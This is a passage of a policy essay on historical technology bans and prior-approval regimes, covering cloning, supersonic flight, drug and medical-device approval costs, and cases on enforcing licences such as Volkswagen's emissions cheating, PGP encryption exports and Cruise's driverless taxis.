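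Bans are probably only part of the explanation, because American clinics have not produced a cloned child either. The FDA's claim of authority over cloning may have discouraged some of them, but cloning is also very dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first two monkeys cloned by the same method, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A doctor who tried it with patients could expect miscarriages and dead babies, and lawsuits as a result.

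Demand for human cloning is also low, which is why Sandberg gives the bans little credit for preventing it. Most infertile couples can try IVF or use a donor. The bans would matter more if cloning became safe, since some people might then want to copy a dead child. Companies already clone pets for grieving owners.

According to Arizona State University's *How do we regulate advanced technologies along social or ethical lines?* (2017), Marchant found that people's unease about cloning animals was mainly religious and ethical, but American regulators could consider only safety and efficacy. A licensing agency with those limits would have to approve human cloning once it was safe enough. Legislators who think cloning or heritable genome editing is wrong in itself therefore need a ban.

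### Supersonic flight over the United States

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a sonic boom that people on the ground hear along its whole route. In 1964 the FAA tested the public's tolerance by having military jets make about 1,250 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, had already flown but did not carry paying passengers until 1976.

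FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency had no objection to speed itself, but limited speed rather than noise because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. The 1973 rule let companies apply for special authorisation to make test flights, partly so that they could show that future aircraft produced no boom on the ground. The rule therefore required prior approval for tests but banned supersonic passenger services outright, however quiet the aircraft.

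The FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land gave manufacturers little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner, because even a quiet one could not have flown at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because supersonic airliners had other problems. Congress had stopped funding an American model in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued the rule. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel, and only 14 entered service. Its sonic boom raised air pressure on the ground by about two pounds per square foot, which would probably have exceeded any noise limit the public accepted.

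The ban may therefore have done less damage to Concorde than to the quieter aircraft that might have followed. The FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019) notes that one of the old authorisation provisions had never been used. That could mean that nobody was interested in supersonic flight, or that the ban had deterred those who were.

Mach cutoff is one way to keep a sonic boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warmer air at low altitude, so the shock waves from an aircraft flying high and only slightly faster than sound can bend upwards before they reach the ground. Pilots need the right altitude, speed and weather. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 under a special authorisation.

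In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025. The FAA missed the deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The proposal would replace the ban with a requirement for prior approval. An operator could fly faster than sound if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. The FAA would first have to accept the operator's evidence that it could meet this limit, but the operator would not need permission for each flight.

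The new limit is closer to the actual harm than a speed limit is, but, as Aerospace America points out, it is based on pressure rather than how much a boom annoys people. It would also exclude some quieter designs, such as NASA's experimental X-59, whose shape is meant to soften the boom rather than keep it from reaching the ground. The FAA wants more research before it allows booms above 0.11 pounds per square foot.

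The public comment period on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026. The House passed a bill in March that would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. The 1973 rule remains in force until the FAA issues a final rule. Supersonic airliners will also need noise standards for take-off and landing, which the order required the FAA to finish by June 2027.

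### Whether the bans were needed

The table gives the four dates for each case.

| | Feasibility | Law | First use | First recognised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets | By 1863 | 1868 | 1860s, on a small scale | 1860s |
| Bombing from the air | 1849, unmanned balloons | 1899, for five years | 1849; 1911 from an aeroplane | By 1914 |
| Blinding laser weapons | By 1991, American prototypes | 1998, after agreement in 1995 | None confirmed | Possibly 1991 |
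| Human reproductive cloning | 1996 in sheep; unproven in people | 1991 in Germany; 2001 in Britain | None verified | None in people |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1968, first flight of the Soviet Tu-144 | 1973 | None in passenger service; 1976 elsewhere | By the 1960s, from military aircraft |

Lasers and supersonic flight are the clearest examples of technologies that were feasible but not yet deployed for a particular use when that use was banned. Cloning is a weaker example because nobody has shown that it would work in people.

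The bans that lasted covered a narrow use that few people were committed to, and they left substitutes. Armies barred from using blinding lasers kept their laser range-finders and guns, infertile couples had IVF instead of cloning, and airlines that couldn't fly supersonic over land had ordinary jets. The ban on bombing from the air didn't last because nothing else could strike a city far behind the front, and several powers were already investing in aircraft when the ban came up for renewal. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas adds that countries have found it easier to give up a technology when its payoff was distant and uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell during development.

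A sceptic would say that these bans were hardly needed. The Pentagon concluded that its rifle-mounted laser had little value, and that the laser's backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. American airlines had turned down Concorde before the FAA's rule was final. On this view, the bans lasted because few people wanted to break them, whereas the 1899 ban failed once the use it prohibited became valuable.

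The sceptic is largely right about cloning but less convincing about lasers. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the ICRC said laser weapons were on the verge of large-scale production. The ICRC had campaigned for the ban and had reason to stress the danger, but Norinco was already advertising its weapon, and the US Army had planned to spend another $17 million on its own. The Pentagon's low opinion of the rifle-mounted laser became public only after Perry had changed the policy, when officials had reason to play down what they were giving up.

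The ban on supersonic flight over land also restrained people who wanted to fly at that speed. British Airways and Air France flew Concorde across the Atlantic for 27 years, but when the American airline Braniff operated it between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it had to stay below the speed of sound.

Demand can also change after a ban begins. Bombing from the air seemed of little use in 1899, and the ban's five-year limit let governments reconsider just as bombing was becoming practical. The supersonic rule had no expiry date and was still in force more than fifty years later, after Boom had shown that an aircraft could break the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground.

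## What prior approval costs and how it affects innovation

Prior approval requires the applicant to run and document tests, and the authority to pay people to review the results. Users go without the product until the authority approves it, and they never get it if the authority wrongly refuses. In return, the authority keeps some harmful products off the market.

Testing costs and officials' salaries are easy to count, but the losses to people who would have benefited from a delayed or refused product go unrecorded, because those people usually never find out what they missed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulators have little reason to weigh those losses. They take the blame when a product they approved goes wrong, get little credit when one goes well, and rarely have to answer for blocking a good one.

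### When approval pays

Approval is worth its costs if

p·s·H > (1 − p)(B·d + f·V) + C

The left side is the average harm that approval prevents per product. It multiplies p, the chance that a product is harmful, by s, the share of harmful products the authority catches, and by H, the harm each one would do. On the right, B is the monthly benefit of a good product and d is the delay in months. The authority wrongly refuses a share f of good products, and each refusal loses V. The formula multiplies these losses by (1 − p) because delay and refusal cause losses only when the product is good. C is the direct cost of the review and of any tests the company would not have run anyway.

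Suppose, using invented figures in billions of dollars, that 2 per cent of products are harmful and the authority catches 60 per cent of those. A good product is worth 1 a month, and approval delays it by one month. The authority also refuses 5 per cent of good products, at a loss of 10 each, and the direct cost of approval is 0.05 per product. The expected cost per product is then 0.98 × (1 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) + 0.05, or 1.52. If a harmful product would do H of damage, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.6 × H, or 0.012H. Approval is therefore worthwhile if H is more than about $127 billion. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so this is equivalent to nearly 10,000 deaths.

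Delay makes up 0.98 of the 1.52, and false refusals another 0.49. The table shows how the break-even harm, in billions of dollars, changes with the risk and the delay.

| Chance that a product is harmful | One month's delay | Six months' delay | Twelve months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 256 | 1,081 | 2,071 |
| 2 per cent | 127 | 535 | 1,025 |
| 10 per cent | 23 | 98 | 188 |

A longer review may catch more harmful products, but that only partly makes up for the delay. At a 2 per cent risk, a six-month review that caught every harmful product would still be justified only if H were above $321 billion. Approval is therefore easiest to justify for classes of product that are often dangerous, and when the authority can decide quickly.

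Officials often don't know p or H, especially for frontier AI, but they can assume a value for one and calculate how high the other must be to justify requiring approval. With a one-month delay and the other figures unchanged, a product that could do $1 trillion of damage would justify requiring approval if it had more than about a one in 390 chance of being harmful. People may find it easier to agree on whether the chance is above that level than on its exact size.

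Irreversible harm strengthens the case for approval. If a regulator can recall a faulty product after the first accidents, approval prevents only the harm done before the recall. For example, a product might do $500 billion of damage if it could not be withdrawn, but only $50 billion if the regulator could recall it quickly. If approval breaks even at $127 billion of damage, it is worth its cost only in the first case. A regulator that holds a product back can also release it later with better information, but nobody can recall an organism that has spread through the wild.

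Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a cancer patient dies a year before a drug that could have helped is approved. And if H is the end of civilisation, the formula justifies requiring approval, however slow and costly, even for products with only a far-fetched chance of causing it. Officials therefore need some evidence about p before they rely on a very large H.

The formula leaves out products that companies never start to develop because they expect approval to cost too much. Much of the research on approval and innovation tries to measure that loss.

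### The cost of an approved drug

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate the average cost of developing a new drug. They took the cost per patient from thousands of clinical trial contracts and multiplied it by the number of patients and trials that a typical drug needs. After adding the costs of laboratory work and later studies, they estimated that a successful drug cost an average of $172.7 million in 2018 dollars.

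Most drugs fail, so the next step was to divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage would reach the market. Phase I trials cost about $7 million per drug, but only about one in eight of the drugs that enter them wins approval, so companies spend about $57 million on Phase I trials for each approved drug. Counting failures raised the total to $515.8 million. The last step was to add the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11 per cent a year, which brought the total to $879.3 million. The average total ranged from $379 million for drugs against infections to $1.76 billion for painkillers and anaesthetics.

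The FDA's review accounted for only $2.6 million of the direct spending, although it took 16 months on average. Carpenter likewise says that the main expense of approval in general is the experiments that come before the decision.

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, started from company accounts instead. They compared the research spending of 268 drug developers with the months patients spent in their trials, and applied the resulting cost per patient-month to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The mean cost, including failures and the cost of capital, was $1.31 billion, and the median was $708 million. Leaving out two unusually expensive drugs reduced the mean to $950 million. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, reported earlier estimates ranging from $944 million to $2.8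 billion.

These estimates cover the whole cost of developing a drug, and regulation accounts for only part of it. A company would run some trials even if no law required them, because doctors want evidence and injured patients can sue. Researchers have to compare companies under different rules to find the cost of approval.

### Engineered crops and nuclear reactors

Two industry surveys estimate how much of the cost of a new engineered crop trait comes from regulation. The consultancy Phillips McDougall asked six large seed companies about traits, such as resistance to an insect, that they introduced between 2008 and 2012. A trait cost $136 million on average, of which $35 million, or 26 per cent, was spent on regulatory tests and applications. Another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, repeated the survey for 2017 to 2022. The total had fallen to $115 million, but the regulatory part had risen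 to $43 million, or 38 per cent. CropLife International, which represents the companies, commissioned both surveys, and the companies supplied the figures. The regulatory costs cover approvals in several countries, because farmers are reluctant to grow a crop that major importers might turn away.

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for design certification. It applied at the end of 2016, the NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. Some of the $500 million paid for engineering that any reactor would need. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2015 that developing and certifying a new design cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including only $50 million to $75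 million in NRC fees.

NuScale's reactor was certified but was still too expensive to sell. A group of utilities in Utah planned to build the first plant, but cancelled the project in November 2023 after its expected cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, largely because of higher interest rates and more expensive materials.

The cost of building American reactors rose steeply from the late 1960s, partly because regulators added requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI Impacts states that safety oversight increased construction costs tenfold, but detailed studies do not support blaming regulation for the whole increase.

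Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of American nuclear plants in *Joule* in 2020. More than half of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects had been up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Regulation could have caused some of the soft costs, since inspections and design changes leave crews waiting, so its share is hard to isolate.

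In 2016 Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in France and fell in South Korea, though all three countries licensed their reactors. France and South Korea each relied on one large utility that built the same few designs repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different ones. The study left out interest during construction, so it understates the cost of delay, but it shows that a country can require licences without a tenfold increase in costs.

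The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had a combined licence before their main construction began. They still opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. The builders started with an incomplete design, had few experienced workers, and had to replace their main contractor when it went bankrupt.

### New drugs after 1962

The 1962 drug law is the classic test of whether approval reduces innovation. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never marketed before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

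In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the entire drop. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions. He then predicted how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules, and attributed the difference between that prediction and the actual number to the law.

Peltzman then compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the loss of effective ones, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, the law had a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Peltzman also found that ineffective drugs made up less than a tenth of new chemical entities both before and after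 1962, which suggests that the law kept out effective drugs along with ineffective ones.

The weakness of this method is that it counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Scientists may already have made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, who might have become more careful even without a new law. Better toxicology had made safety testing more expensive. Their estimates suggest that the number of new drugs per dollar of research was already falling by about 10 per cent a year before 1960.

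Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from these other causes. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and the same fear after thalidomide, but Britain did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of nearly three in Britain and about six in the United States. From more detailed calculations, Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the American law had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, and that this accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

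The comparison is limited because it had only two years of British data from before 1962. Britain also introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and the American law raised costs for British companies that sold drugs in America. Both changes made Britain look worse than it would have with no new regulation, so the estimate is, if anything, too low. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced innovation, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

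A simpler method is to compare which drugs patients could get in different countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell studied the years from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Because of this "drug lag", as it was called, Americans waited years for several beta blockers, which prevent deaths after heart attacks. But the wait also protected them from practolol, a less safe beta blocker that Britain approved first. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

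The benefits of the 1962 law are harder to measure, because disasters that its stricter rules may have averted are much harder to identify than missing drugs. Thalidomide isn't one of them, since the FDA had blocked it under the older Act.

### Medical devices

The first company to bring out a new kind of medical device waits longer for approval than those that follow, which raises its costs. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School, found that the first entrant in a category of high-risk devices in the United States spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than the next. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that pioneers were approved faster than later entrants.

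Stern found that approval times depended more on whether the FDA had told applicants what evidence it wanted than on the technology's novelty, which made little difference. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports Stern's finding that later approvals took about 40 per cent less time after the FDA published guidance. The pioneer bears the cost of working out the requirements with the agency, and its competitors benefit.

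Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes. Companies usually have to support a Class III device with clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. For Class II, they usually show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, at an average cost of $24 million. For Class I, they generally just register. Both averages are based on self-reported costs from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young.

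The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers examined 12 moves from Class III to Class II that the agency made on its own initiative, and compared each type of device with similar ones that were not reclassified. Both groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Afterwards, patents and new device submissions for the reclassified types rose by 140 to 337 per cent relative to the comparison devices. Other inventors also cited the new patents two to three times as often, so companies were not simply filing more trivial ones.

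The number of firms entering for the first time rose by 600 per cent, though from a base of one firm per device type every ten years. Soft contact lenses are among the successes. The FDA reclassified them in 1994, a decision that had taken nearly a decade.

Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the FDA moved devices into less regulated classes, and they fell when it moved devices from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall to companies' greater exposure to lawsuits. A company could defend itself in court by showing that its device had gone through the Class II process, and it lost that defence when the requirement ended. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit because a small company can escape a large award by going bankrupt.

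These results are encouraging for deregulation, but they apply to established devices that the FDA had selected as relatively safe. Rogers finds that reclassifying a device early, while people are still discovering how it can fail, can raise risk. The study therefore supports strict approval for a new technology and lighter rules once engineers understand its failures. It doesn't show what would have happened if the FDA had never reviewed the first contact lenses.

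### Trials that take too long

Approval can also change what companies choose to invent. A cancer drug normally has to extend patients' lives to win approval, and the longer patients live, the longer a trial takes to show this. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) gives two examples from prostate cancer. A company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the government paid for an 18-year trial in patients with an early form.

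They matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates and consistently found fewer trials for patients who were likely to live longer. Researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for patients with metastatic cancer, about 10 per cent of whom live at least five years, but only about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70 per cent of whom live that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

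Two findings by Budish and colleagues suggest that waiting time, rather than a lack of scientific opportunities in early cancers, was deterring companies. First, companies did not neglect longer-lived patients when the FDA accepted a surrogate endpoint for their cancer, an early measurement that stands in for survival. Trials for these cancers can be short even when patients live a long time. Second, publicly funded research neglected long trials less than private research did.

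Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for commercial approval. The FDA is only partly responsible, because anyone who wants direct proof of longer survival has to wait for it. They point instead to impatient investors and to patents, which usually run 20 years from filing. A company that spends 15 of those years on trials has only five left to sell the drug without competition.

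Surrogate endpoints shorten the wait for approval but can be misleading. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it slowed the growth of tumours. Further trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011.

Governments can also give back some of the lost patent time. Since 1984, American law has let companies extend a drug patent by up to five years to make up for time spent in trials and review. The European Union has a similar scheme for medicines but not for medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes an economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development for the EU market by about 13 per cent. An extension restores the incentive to develop a product, but patients pay monopoly prices for longer.

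### How approval can help innovation

Approval can also encourage companies to develop good products. Suppose half the sellers of a medicine offer something that works, half offer coloured water, and patients can't tell them apart. Patients will pay only what an even chance of a cure is worth to them. If that is too little to cover the cost of developing a real medicine, honest companies leave and the market fills with coloured water. If a regulator keeps out the coloured water, patients will pay more, and companies have a reason to do research. Airlines and aircraft makers asked for federal rules in the 1920s for a similar reason, to reassure nervous passengers.

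How much this matters depends on how many worthless products there were to remove. Peltzman's figure was low, at less than a tenth. But when the FDA reviewed drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,440 products ineffective. Peltzman counted only new active ingredients, while the FDA's review also covered combinations and new versions of older drugs, many of which added nothing. The efficacy requirement therefore removed many poor products, though a smaller number of them were real inventions.

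The extra tests that approval requires also produce knowledge, and other researchers can learn from the results if they become public. No study has measured the value of this trust and knowledge as directly as Rogers measured the effect of lighter rules on patents. There is therefore better evidence for the costs of approval than for its benefits to innovation, but the costs are not necessarily larger.

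### When blocked use slows later development

Restrictions on use can hold back a technology long after regulators impose them. Costs usually fall by a steady percentage each time an industry doubles its total output, because people learn from building and using the technology. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction and discouraged small experiments with new designs. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely, so reactors stayed expensive and utilities ordered fewer.

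Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their opposition has stopped experiments that might provide the evidence. The ban on overland supersonic flight may have similarly discouraged the development of quieter supersonic aircraft.

The mechanism is plausible, but the nuclear evidence is mixed. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American plants of a standard design cost more than the first, so practice was not reducing costs even while companies were still building. Utilities also cancelled orders in the 1970s because interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Regulation was probably one of several things that slowed learning.

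The loss doesn't necessarily spread to the rest of the economy. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that American growth and innovation continued for decades while nuclear power stalled, because other industries drove them. A similar stall in AI could cause larger losses if AI would otherwise have sped up research in many other fields. Even without a stall, delays to individual models could cause large losses.

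### Large companies, small companies and attempted remedies

A fixed approval cost favours large companies. If approval costs $75 million, a company that expects to sell a million units has to recover $75 from each, while one that expects to sell 10,000 has to recover $7,500. Large companies also have specialists who know what the regulator wants and enough money to survive a delay.

Several studies suggest that prior approval burdens small companies more than large ones. Mulcahy and colleagues found that a patient-month of research cost $11,405 for the smallest fifth of drug developers and $6,289 for the largest fifth. Stern found that small device companies were less likely to be pioneers. Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its rules, small companies with little experience of the agency increased their inventing the most. An established company may therefore support a licensing rule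 because it keeps competitors out. Its proposals should be examined closely for that reason, though the rule could still prevent enough harm to be worthwhile.

Large companies would keep part of their advantage without approval, since they can also run trials more cheaply. Replacing approval with liability would help small companies partly for a bad reason, because those that can go bankrupt do not expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

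Governments have tried to reduce these costs. The FDA waives its application fee, which now exceeds $4 million, for a small company's first drug. Since 1983, companies that develop drugs for rare diseases have received tax credits and seven years of exclusive marketing rights. The Department of Energy paid part of NuScale's development costs. None of these measures requires the regulator to accept weaker evidence.

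Speeding up review may reduce safety. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and average review times fell sharply. But in 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under deadline pressure approved drugs that needed more review.

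Lighter rules for copies of existing products can reduce prices. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds that many more manufacturers entered the market after the FDA began making it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017. The lower prices made it less profitable to invent new drugs, but consumers gained more than they lost.

Mulligan also finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Companies overlapped trial stages that they normally run one after another, and the US government paid for factories to make vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA authorised the first vaccine for emergency use three weeks after Pfizer applied. Emergency authorisation has a lower standard than full approval, but Pfizer had already tested the vaccine on more than 40,000 people.

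## What makes licences and bans enforceable

Approval takes time and money, so a company that ignores the rule gains an advantage over competitors that obey it. Five conditions affect whether it can get away with this. The authority must be able to detect violations, and it is in a much stronger position if it controls a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input, facility or supplier that everyone needs. It also needs truthful evidence from applicants, the power to withdraw permission, and jurisdiction over the places where people could do the work.

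### Detection: satellites launched after a refusal

American companies need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, to communicate with their satellites. In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied to test four satellites, each 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. The FCC refused that December because radar might not track such small objects reliably enough for other satellite operators to avoid them. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket.

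A launch is hard to hide. India's space agency listed the satellites among the rocket's cargo, and they exchanged signals with a ground station in the United States. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported the story in March. The FCC withdrew its permission for Swarm's next test, and in December the company agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer supervision.

The FCC could not bring the satellites back, so detection was useful mainly as a deterrent. The payment was modest for a company that was about to raise $25 million from investors. Swarm had more to fear from being refused future licences, which its whole business depended on. It cooperated, and in 2019 the FCC let it build a network of 150 satellites.

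### Chokepoints: encryption that fitted in a book

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials readily approved only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to try them and read a protected message in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key could take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many guesses as a 40-bit one.

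The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program with strong encryption, PGP, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the software.

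The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while officials kept copies of the keys. Few customers wanted it, and a researcher at AT&T showed that users could bypass the officials' access. From 1997 companies could export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way to recover keys.

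By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales to them, and several judges had ruled that computer code was protected speech. In January 2000 the US government let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after one technical review. People who published source code no longer needed prior approval and only had to notify officials.

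Export controls on encryption did restrain large companies. Microsoft and Netscape sold browsers with weaker encryption abroad for years, because officials could easily find and punish them. That left ordinary foreign customers with poor security, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could download it. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission could use reactor fuel as a chokepoint because companies could not copy it. Computing power may or may not serve the same purpose for frontier AI, but a finished model is a file that can be copied, as PGP was.

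### Truthful evidence: Volkswagen's diesels

A safety test is useful only if the product behaves the same way afterwards. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software turned on the full pollution controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

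The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and paid West Virginia University to check. Engineers used portable instruments to measure three cars' emissions on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. They published the results in May 2014.

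Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but Californian officials tested them again and found little improvement. California and the Environmental Protection Agency then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results, and in September 2015 it admitted the deception. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than $20 billion in the United States, and two employees went to prison there.

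Regulators relied on false evidence from Volkswagen for more than six years. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, Volkswagen knew far more about its product than the officials who approved it. A university could expose the cheating because anyone can get a car and drive it. Outsiders would find this much harder if the company kept the only copies of its product, unless the law gave them access.

### Power to withdraw: Cruise's driverless taxis

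On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said the company's video ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and had noticed the problem but did not mention the dragging.

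On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country two days later. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the same year.

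California could act quickly because it did not have to win a lawsuit first, and because Cruise controlled all of its taxis. The taxis also needed public roads, where police and passers-by would have noticed any that kept running. None of this would have helped to control the encryption program PGP, because no company or official could switch off the copies.

### Jurisdiction: mitochondrial donation in Mexico

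By 2015 British law allowed clinics to be licensed for mitochondrial donation, but American clinics could not offer it. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on health research, describes how Zhang created the embryos in the United States and shipped them to Mexico, where doctors placed one in her womb. Zhang told *New Scientist* that in Mexico "there are no rules". The woman gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

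The FDA responded in 2017 with a letter telling Zhang to stop marketing the treatment. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have since used similar methods to treat infertility, although the evidence for that use is weaker. Other doctors learned less from the Mexican case than from the British programme, because the boy's parents declined further testing unless he needed it medically.

National rules on fertility treatment are unusually easy to escape for people who can afford to travel, because they can have the treatment abroad and bring the resulting child home. A company cannot bring an unapproved drug into the country in the same way.

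Scientists can also move to countries with weaker rules. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (*Innovation and Interdependence*, 2024) studied where gene scientists worked and found that such moves accelerated after CRISPR appeared in 2012. They expect this when a breakthrough offers large rewards, countries have different rules and researchers are free to relocate. A field that needs heavy equipment, or whose experts cannot easily get permission to leave, would be harder to move.

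They also ran an experiment in which Americans read about a hypothetical scandal over genetically altered babies. Support for gene-editing research fell whether the scandal took place in the United States or abroad. This suggests that careful researchers can lose public support because of another country's weak rules, which gives governments a reason to agree on common ones. However, people's answers to an invented story may not predict what they would demand after a real scandal.

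### Heritable genome editing before 2018

Editing the genes of an early embryo can change every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so descendants may inherit the change. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it. Some of the policies were only guidelines, so not all 75 countries necessarily had criminal bans.

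No US federal statute prohibits editing a human embryo in a laboratory, as the Stanford law professor Hank Greely explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. The FDA's authority begins when someone wants to put the embryo into a patient. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Congress has for about a decade included a provision of roughly 100 words in its annual spending bills that stops the FDA from considering such trials. The approval requirement therefore works as a ban, because the only agency that could approve a trial may not consider it. If Congress failed to renew the provision, companies would still need approval but could apply for it.

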